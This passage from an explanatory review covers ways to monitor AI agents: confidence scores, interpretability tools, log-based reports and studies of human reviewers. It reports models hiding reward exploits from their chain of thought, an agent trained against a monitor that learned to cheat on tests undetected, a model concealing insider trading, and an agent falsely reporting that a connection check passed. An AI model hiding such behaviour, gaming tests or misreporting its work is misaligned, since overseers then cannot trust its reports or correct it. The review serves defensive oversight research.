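Across six open models, RUPA's average AUROC on three benchmarks ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. It beat the best competing method for each model by 0.01 to 0.05. For one model, replacing the links with random ones lowered the average from 0.72 to 0.68, so the structure of the links contributes something. The evidence about repetition itself is weaker. In failed runs, the steps that Ma and colleagues rated riskiest averaged 0.98 for repetition and 0.88 for stagnation, but the paper gives no comparable figures for successful runs.

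These results do not refute *Last Step Matters*. The main comparison leaves out stated confidence, which is the strongest signal at completion. The comparison's AUROC values are also for complete runs. The researchers report that RUPA also leads on partial runs, but they tested this with only one model on two benchmarks.

*Last Step Matters* itself contains evidence that repetition helps predict failure early in a run. In a small experiment on BrowseComp, a second model monitored GLM-4.7's runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. At completion, stated confidence was the better predictor, with 0.93 compared with the monitor's 0.81. An AUROC of 0.68 is still low for an alarm, since it corresponds to catching about 16% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5% if the scores follow normal distributions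 with equal spread.

The most relevant figures for the shop come from a preliminary test by Ma and colleagues on τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*. Qwen3.5-27B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 on airline tasks and 0.52 on retail tasks. Random scores had AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.47, which suggests a small sample. Still, the test gives no reason to assume that the 0.85 from research questions carries over to customer service.

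### Training a predictor on past outcomes

Developers can also train an agent to forecast its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent at each step with 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is the outcome of the whole run (1 for success, 0 for failure). Rabanser and colleagues use the same formula for predictability. The agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true probability of success. If that probability is 70%, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%.

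On ALFWorld, four versions of this training raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara found that almost all of the gain came from recognising hard tasks rather than failing attempts. When the agent succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others, training did not detectably improve its ability to tell them apart. In a second environment, TextWorld, this ability improved somewhat in the first few steps. Such forecasts would mainly help a shop decide which requests to send to staff from the start.

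A separate predictor can delay its verdict until it has enough evidence. The one in *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops a run only if its confidence in success or failure is at least 90%. On τ²-bench, it stopped 45% of runs early and predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of those runs.

### Draft answers and actions that cannot be undone

A warning at the end of a run is still useful if nobody has acted on the result. Li and colleagues compared two existing ways of using an agent's stated confidence. In the first, the agent stops to reflect and replan whenever its confidence falls below 80% during a run. In the second, the agent finishes the run, and if its final confidence is below 90%, it starts again and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers for both models on all three benchmarks. Interrupting a run can also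 stop the agent from switching to a better path by itself.

Restarting a search costs only time and computing, but a refund agent that starts again after step 6 might pay the customer twice. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor should estimate how much an intervention would improve the outcome, and not only how likely failure is:

benefit = expected result if someone intervenes − expected result if the agent continues.

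Suppose a $54 refund has a 30% chance of being wrong, the shop can't recover the money once it is paid, and an employee can check the refund for $2 and always finds the mistake if there is one. Checking before payment saves about $14 on average (0.3 × $54 − $2). Checking after payment loses $2, even though the probability of failure is the same.

An intervention may stop being useful well before a run ends. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama 3.1-8B. Both models' stated confidence in the mistaken action averaged over 84%. The models got back on course in about six in ten of these runs, but at most one in ten succeeded, because the models had used up too many steps while off course.

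But an agent's first visible mistake is not always what makes it fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from different points in failed runs to estimate the chance of success at each step. That chance did not fall at 66% of the steps that leading models had labelled as the error, so intervening there would have interrupted an agent that was no worse off than before.

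A shop can avoid some of this problem by having the agent draft each refund before issuing it. The agent would prepare the order number, sum and payment method, state its confidence in the complete draft, and call the refund tool only if that confidence is high enough. The check would then come after the agent has decided but before any money moves. The shop would first have to test whether the agent's confidence in such drafts is higher for right refunds than for wrong ones. This approach does not suit the hydrogen agent, which has to respond to a possible leak before it has finished investigating.

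## What explanations of an agent's internal workings can show

An operator cannot tell from a low confidence score what the agent has got wrong, if anything. In the design by Flehmig and colleagues, the transparency layer is supposed to show this after a novelty alarm, so that the operator can distinguish a failing agent from one that is adapting correctly to something new.

An explanation of an agent's internal workings helps an operator catch failures only if it tends to look different when the agent is failing than when it is succeeding. Suppose an agent would fail on 10 of 100 novel tasks, and the operator stops every task where the explanation looks wrong. If the explanation looks wrong in 7 of the 10 failures and 9 of the 90 successes, she stops 16 tasks, 44% of which would have failed. If it looks wrong in 70% of both groups, she stops 70 tasks, only 10% of which would have failed,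 which is no better than stopping tasks at random.

A model's raw parameters are useless as an explanation because there are too many for a person to read. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion. The techniques below condense a model's workings, or its record of actions, into something a person can read.

| Technique | What goes in | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | One input and the model's response to it | A heat map over the input |
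| Chain of thought | The text a model writes before it answers or acts | The same text, or a summary |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, the numbers a network computes internally | A list of active features with labels |
| Probe or contrast vector | Activations, and labelled examples to learn from | One score, such as "likely wrong" |
| Evidence report | Logged messages, tool calls and results | Decisions to check, with links to the records |

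### Heat maps for image classifiers

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how much a label's score *S* would change if each pixel in the image *x* changed slightly. Grad-CAM, another common method, works on a late layer of the network and highlights larger regions. On a photograph of a returned bottle, the shop's employee might see a bright patch over a crack or the courier's sticker.

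In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Maps that explain a model's decisions should differ a lot in both tests.

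Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and its combination with Grad-CAM both produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model.

Two further methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, had mixed results. When the weights in the top layers were random, the signed values of the maps no longer correlated with those of the original maps, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The reason can be seen in a linear model, *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), but gradient times input is (*w*₁*x*₁, *w*₂*x*₂). Where a pixel is black, *x* is zero, so the map is also zero whatever the weights are. The outline of a white digit on a black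 background therefore remains visible however the model is changed.

Flehmig and colleagues cite this test as evidence that saliency maps look alike for trained and untrained networks, but this is true of only some methods. Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

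Passing the random-weight test is only a minimal requirement. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Both classifiers' Grad-CAM maps passed the random-weight test. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers flagged were wrong, so a warning about individual errors would have been useful.

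For each flagged finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

*E* = share of the map's total inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that this region covers.

A map spread evenly over the image has *E* = 1. If plausible maps accompanied correct findings, *E* would be higher for correct findings than for wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from wrong findings made by the first classifier, a convolutional network. The margin is how far the classifier's score lies above its threshold.

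| Hospital | Map concentration (*E*) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The maps did little to help reveal errors because a confident false finding, like a correct one, is based on what looks like strong evidence of disease in the chest.

Combining the maps with confidence did not improve error detection either. At the training hospital, among findings of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so a detector fitted there treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and adding the maps lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023. For both classifiers at every site, the confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011. Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal reflects a different mix of diseases. Whatever the cause, a rule for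 reading the maps that worked in testing could mislead an operator in a new setting, where novelty alarms are most likely. But the study scored the maps with a formula and had no radiologists read them, and a person might notice something that *E* does not capture.

Someone who knows the subject can sometimes tell from an explanation whether a model relies on genuine features. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Their saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that distinguish left from right. A radiologist knows that a marker is not a sign of disease. But the maps displayed both kinds of region in the same way, so they would not help a viewer who did not already know which features were genuine. After a novelty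 alarm, the operator may not know this either.

Software can also search for unusual heat maps. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a method that groups similar maps and looks for outlying groups, which revealed that a horse detector was relying on photographers' watermarks. As with an alarm from an out-of-distribution detector, a person still has to decide whether an outlying group reflects valid or spurious behaviour.

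### Reasoning text that leaves things out

An agent built on a language model can show the operator its chain of thought, which is easier to read than a heat map. The text is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models that tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it. If inserting a mistake into a step does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that step.

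*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In another experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flawed rewards on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments their reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

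A faithfulness rate of 25% would mean that when a refund agent followed an instruction hidden in a customer's message, its reasoning mentioned the instruction only one time in four. But *Lie to Me* stresses that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single rate is reliable. It also cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though with only one type of hint.

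METR raised a more basic objection in a 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. A model can follow a simple hint without any written reasoning, so it can leave the hint out of its chain of thought without doing worse on the task. If using the hint takes several steps, the model generally has to write them down, and a reader can find them. On this view, chains of thought are most informative about complicated behaviour, which is also the behaviour operators would most want to catch.

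Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. *Lie to Me* separates it from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning was far better at catching attempts to cheat on tests than one that saw only its actions and outputs. When they trained the agent against the monitor too strongly, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Incriminating reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence of misbehaviour than innocent-looking reasoning is of good behaviour. For example, an operator has good reason to stop a refund agent if it writes that it will skip the customer's confirmation.

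A transparency layer should also capture the agent's reasoning itself instead of asking the agent for an explanation afterwards. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies differences between what models write while reasoning and what they put in their answers, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning may be the more faithful of the two. Capturing the reasoning may not be possible if the supplier filters it before displaying it, as Flehmig and colleagues warn.

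An agent's stated reasoning can accurately show how it reached a conclusion even when the conclusion is false. For example, a tool may have supplied a false price, or the hydrogen agent may have wrongly blamed a drifting sensor. The operator needs other evidence to judge whether the conclusion is true.

Korbak and colleagues (2025) called monitorability a "new and fragile" opportunity, because nothing guarantees that models will keep reasoning in readable text. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose it. Developers may train a model to satisfy a monitor, or accidentally let the model's reasoning affect its grade in training. Grading only the answers may also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Models may also come to reason in internal vectors instead of words. The paper adds reward misspecification, in which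 the rewards do not match what the developer wants.

OpenAI has said that monitorability decreased in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. A company that relies on reasoning text would therefore have to repeat its own tests whenever it changed models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites early work by METR on measuring monitorability and a proposal by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to track how a model's architecture affects it.

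### Readable features inside the network

Activations do not depend on what a model chooses to write, but they are hard to read. A single number in a network rarely stands for one concept. Many concepts seem instead to correspond to directions, which are fixed combinations of numbers. In an example from Flehmig and colleagues, the words "Eiffel Tower" move a model's activations along a direction for "this is Paris", while "Big Ben" does not. If the activations form a vector *z*, the aim is to write it as a sum of a few such directions:

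*z* ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*ₘ*d*ₘ, with most of the *x* values equal to zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the directions. Its encoder turns *z* into the strengths *x*, and its decoder uses them to produce a reconstruction *ẑ*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + λ(|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₘ|).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so the network learns to use only a few at a time. Someone then labels each feature by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly. For the refund agent, the operator might see the labels "return request", "card payment" and "complaint".

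Flehmig and colleagues note that a feature's meaning can be ambiguous, and that current methods do not consistently find a complete set of features with one meaning each. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders have shown promise with scarce or corrupted data, especially when the misleading features are simple, but often fail on out-of-distribution data. This is a serious weakness for a layer that runs only after a novelty alarm. One likely reason for these failures is that an autoencoder can describe a new input only with the directions it already has. For example, the "return request" feature might be active for the customer who destroyed her recalled bottle, although she has nothing to return.

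Even accurate labels for an agent's internal features may not reveal an error. For example, features for prices and refunds would probably be active whether the agent subtracted the right price or the wrong one.

### A landing system that checks for runway features

Features are more useful if engineers know which ones a correct output depends on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a network that locates the four corners of a runway in images from an approaching aircraft. Other software can then calculate the aircraft's position from the corners. The monitor rejects the network's output if the internal features it should depend on are absent.

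1. The network divides each image into 256 patches and computes a vector of 384 numbers for each.
2. An algorithm called K-SVD, an older alternative to the sparse autoencoder, finds 512 directions and describes each vector with eight of them.
3. The researchers sort the features by how evenly they occur across images from four sources, such as a flight simulator and satellite maps. The more even half count as content, such as runway edges. The rest count as style, such as one source's colours.
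4. A classifier estimates whether enough of the relevant features are present in the image as a whole.

The classifier's formula is

*p* = σ(*b* + β₁*a*₁ + … + β₅₁₂*a*₅₁₂), with *b* ≤ 0 and every β ≥ 0,

where *a* is 1 for an active feature and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Because *b* cannot be positive and no weight can be negative, the classifier leans towards rejection by default, and an active feature can only increase trust in the output. Suppose *b* is −3 and the weights are 2.5 for a runway edge, 2 for a threshold marking and 1 for the horizon. With all three active, *p* is 0.92. With only the horizon, it is 0.12.

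The fitted classifier used about 34 of the 512 features and had an AUROC of 0.96. About 78% of the selected features were content features, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An operator could also see which features were missing, which a Mahalanobis distance does not show.

In principle, this monitor could distinguish failure from adaptation. If a runway in unfamiliar haze still activated the right features, the monitor would accept the output, while a novelty detector might reject it. Valentin and colleagues did not test this, however. They compared images that contained the runway with crops that left out all four of its corners. The AUROC therefore measures how well the monitor detects a missing runway, and the study does not report how well it detects the network's errors when the runway is there. (The researchers call the rejected images out-of-model-scope, but they mean that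 features are missing, whereas Guérin and colleagues mean that the output is wrong.)

The difference matters because the network can find a runway and still place its corners badly. Its typical error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. Parallel runways are another problem because the expected features would presumably all be active even if the network marked the corners of the wrong runway. About 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways.

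Reliance on content features did not predict accuracy well either. Two versions of the network placed 82% and 80% of their weight on content, a difference within the margin of error, but their mean errors were 4.4 and 7.4 pixels. The method would also be hard to apply to the refund agent, because nobody has a list of the internal features that a correct refund requires.

### Scores read from activations

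A developer can skip the list of features and look for a single direction associated with failure. To build a contrast vector, the developer runs the model on contrasting examples and subtracts the average activations:

*v* = average *z* for unreliable examples − average *z* for reliable examples.

The score of a new case is *v* · *z*, which rises as the activations *z* move in the "unreliable" direction *v*. A linear probe is similar, but learns its weights from labelled outcomes, usually with the formula *p*(wrong) = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*). A probe gives the operator a number but no reasons, so it is more like the confidence signals in the previous section than an explanation. Its advantage is that the agent does not have to report its own uncertainty.

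The main danger is that the reliable and unreliable examples also differ in other ways. Suppose activations had two coordinates, one for Portuguese and one for confusion. The shop's reliable examples are in English and average (0, 0). Most of its unreliable examples are in Portuguese, and they average (2, 1), so the contrast vector is also (2, 1). A Portuguese request that the agent handles correctly, at (2, 0), scores 4, while an English request that it gets wrong, at (0, 1), scores only 1. The probe is mainly detecting novelty, so it would stop the Portuguese task that the agent handles correctly instead of the English one that it gets wrong.

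Probes can find information about errors in a model's activations. The monitor in *Beyond the Black Box* reads these activations to detect omitted tool calls. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a probe to judge whether the intermediate answers in a model's reasoning were correct. Stopping the model when the probe rated an answer as correct cut the text it generated by 24% without reducing accuracy.

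Probes have had mixed results under distribution shift. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset generalised poorly to others, which suggests that models have no single internal signal for truth. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had better results with probes trained on simple examples of honesty and deception. On more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading, the probes achieved an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, though the researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence. A deception probe also would not be expected to detect an honest error, such as an agent misreading a price.

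A developer could check whether a probe suits the transparency layer by calculating its AUROC on novel tasks alone, including some that the agent handled correctly and some that it got wrong. If the test also included familiar tasks, a probe that detected only novelty could score well whenever the agent failed more often on novel ones.

### Reports built from the agent's records

An operator can also check what the agent did instead of how the model worked. The log contains the agent's messages, tool calls and results, but it may be too long to read. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose software that groups related records into units consisting of a demand, the agent's action and its response, then sorts the units by task and links related tasks. The software does this with fixed rules and no language model. A language model then reads the organised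 log and reports which decisions the user should verify, citing the records. The model may misinterpret the records, but the user can open each cited one and check.

The researchers tested the method on 100 real software projects in which a user had objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitoring model received the log up to the objection and had to identify that decision. With raw logs, the eight models cited a correct record in 34–55% of cases. Organising the logs raised this to 37–61%, and every model improved. With raw logs, three of the models cited a correct record in an average of 67% of cases for the shortest third of logs and 42% for the longest third. Organising the longest logs raised that average by about 11 points.

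These cases all contained a decision worth reporting. To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 cases like these and 50 with no such decision.

| Model | Raw log: decisions caught | Raw log: false-alarm rate | Organised log: decisions caught | Organised log: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
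| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 improved the most when given organised logs instead of raw ones, but most of its alarms would still be false if only one project in ten contained a decision worth reporting. In that case, about 27% of its alarms would be real with organised logs, up from 12% with raw logs.

The researchers examined the cases from real projects that these three models got wrong when given organised logs. In every case, the model's input included the relevant records, but the model failed to recognise or fully explain what they meant.

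The study compares organised logs with raw ones, so it does not establish whether reports based on logs are better than chains of thought. But one example shows what a log can add. An agent had to speed up an experiment and confirm that a connection to an outside service worked. It reported that the check had passed, but the log showed that the program had reused a stored response and sent no live request. A faithful chain of thought could have contained the same false claim, because the agent took the passed check as proof that the connection worked. With the new review process, the agent examined the log and corrected its report. The study had only five examples, each run once with the process and once without it.

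A log records which order the refund agent opened and whether the customer agreed to the refund, but not why the agent chose that order or what it intends to do next. Reasoning text may reveal a bad plan before the agent acts on it. Logs and reasoning text are most useful together. If the hydrogen agent writes that a sensor is drifting, the operator can check the log to see whether the agent compared that sensor with another one.

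## How well human operators find an agent's errors

A log may contain evidence of a wrong refund, but someone has to read it and recognise the error. In the two-layer design, the operator has to notice the alarm, understand what triggered it, judge whether the agent is handling the situation, and stop the agent in time if it isn't. The closest evidence on how well people do this comes from developers and office workers checking agents' work, and from radiologists reading mammograms with advice from an AI system.

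### How closely people watch their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work at least weekly. The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before the agent started, such as a list of things it must never delete. They also planned the task with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result.

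Most operators never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the others only skimmed it. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Even when they caught a mistake midway, the agent often failed to recover. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, so people may behave differently with agents that run for hours. Still, operators who aren't watching depend on an alarm to get their attention.

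### Alarm overload

An operator can respond to a limited number of alarms. EEMUA 191, an alarm-management guideline used in the process industry, treats an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. One alarm every ten minutes adds up to 48 in an eight-hour shift. The invented refund monitor from the first section raises 135 alarms per 1,000 cases at its middle threshold, so one employee could cover about 355 cases a shift. If the monitor checked 50 inputs per task and raised 2.5 false alarms per task, the employee would reach 48 alarms after about 19 tasks. These workloads may still be too high, because a plant alarm usually has a prescribed response, whereas after a novelty alarm the operator first has to work out whether anything is wrong.

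Users of coding agents already face a similar overload, because many of these agents ask for permission before a risky action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted under automatic approval. Some users had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on the user's files. A user who approved a routine-looking installation script therefore also approved whatever code it contained. A refund prompt with only the tool's name and an order number would be similarly unhelpful, because the employee needs to see the amount, the destination of the money and whether the customer agreed.

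A record of approvals is also poor evidence that the permission prompts were unnecessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modelling, without tests on people, that a stricter monitor can be less safe because it tires the reviewer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. One monitor sends the reviewer the 100 most suspect actions, including 16 of the dangerous ones, and she catches 90% of those, or about 14. Another monitor sends her all 1,000, and fatigue cuts her catch rate to 50%, so she catches only 10. The shorter list is safer here because the monitor ranks actions well. If the list included fewer than 12 of the dangerous actions, she would catch more by reviewing all 1,000, even when tired.

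### Checks that could not expose the defect

An operator examining a case has to choose what to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Looks Fine to Me*, first by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry, and one said they checked less once the system had proved reliable. Some did not realise they had been careless until something went visibly wrong.

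The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, so it still passed the automatic test that participants had to run before handing in their work. In the remaining two, the code had a defect that made the test fail, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

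Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since they couldn't hand in the work until the test passed. Success on silent defects ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. It also rose with self-rated Python skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

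Few participants relied on the automatic test alone. The table follows the 71 tasks through the main route to a repair.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent delivered code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant made some further check | 65 |
| The check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
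| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.

The most common reason participants missed a defect was that their checks could not have exposed it. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Many participants instead reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code.

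Professional developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several recognised that this is only as reliable as the tests.

Participants were usually confident even when they had failed to fix a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where this happened (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had succeeded. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. These times include getting the agent to write the code, but they suggest that an alarm every ten minutes could leave too little time for a careful review.

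In one respect, errors were probably easier to detect in the experiment than they would be in operation. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, so participants were often reminded that it made mistakes, while a shop's employee might see hundreds of correct refunds between errors. However, one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were high.

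### How the display affects error finding

A better display might direct the operator to the right evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design one through three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

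In the first study, participants used the existing display while the agent worked on three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Participants found the display long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

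The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps. The citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, showed whether the agent had met them, and stated any assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
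|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart of the plan doesn't show that mistake. The developers in the interview study could miss such mistakes too, since many treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done.

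In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with one that linked the specification to the full record of the agent's actions. Participants identified wrong answers in 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. Their published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from the right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old display.

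The new display also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the old display. One possible reason is the green tick beside each requirement marked as completed. The researchers wrote these labels by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

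### Automation bias and complacency

Long before language models, researchers described two related problems in how people work with automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Complacency is the decline in monitoring that follows when a system works reliably. An employee reviewing an agent's refunds shows automation bias if she accepts one even though the order on her screen shows a different price. She has become complacent if she no longer looks at the orders because the last 200 refunds were right.

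In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias among 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They also saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

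| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The suggestions came from a simulated system that erred on 30% of the later images, so the percentages do not carry over to clinical practice. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the study also had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. The table therefore doesn't show how much of each gap arose because wrong advice lowered accuracy and how much because right advice raised it. In another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence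 of humanness*, a paper on medical education.

The absence of a warning can also mislead people. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an experiment in which the AI system sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the images of cancer less often and for less time. Employees at a shop who spot-check refunds that raised no novelty alarm may likewise assume that those refunds are correct. Both the detector and the employees would then miss failures on familiar inputs.

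### Judging an agent in an unfamiliar situation

A novelty alarm sends operators the cases they are likely to have the least experience with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. In the interview study, some developers said they simply trusted the agent when it used a software library they didn't know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

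Explanations do not reliably help operators find an agent's errors. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested people's decisions with AI assistance in three tasks, on both familiar and out-of-distribution cases. Results differed clearly between the two kinds of case, so a company that tests its operators only on ordinary cases could misjudge how they will perform after a novelty alarm. Interactive explanations made the assistance seem more useful, but they improved decisions little and may have reinforced people's biases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A company therefore needs to test the same real operators with and without explanations on cases the agent gets wrong.

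### Remedies in the interface and in training

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects remedies from research on automation and human–computer interaction. It is a position paper and tests none of them, so the evidence for each must come from other sources.

Several of their suggestions would reduce the number of decisions an operator makes. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, and the agent can finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes together. For refunds, a fixed check could recalculate every total, leaving employees to decide questions such as whether an ambiguous reply counts as a yes. This should reduce fatigue if the software's checks are sound. If they aren't, a passed check could reassure employees as the passed test reassured Dissanayake's participants.

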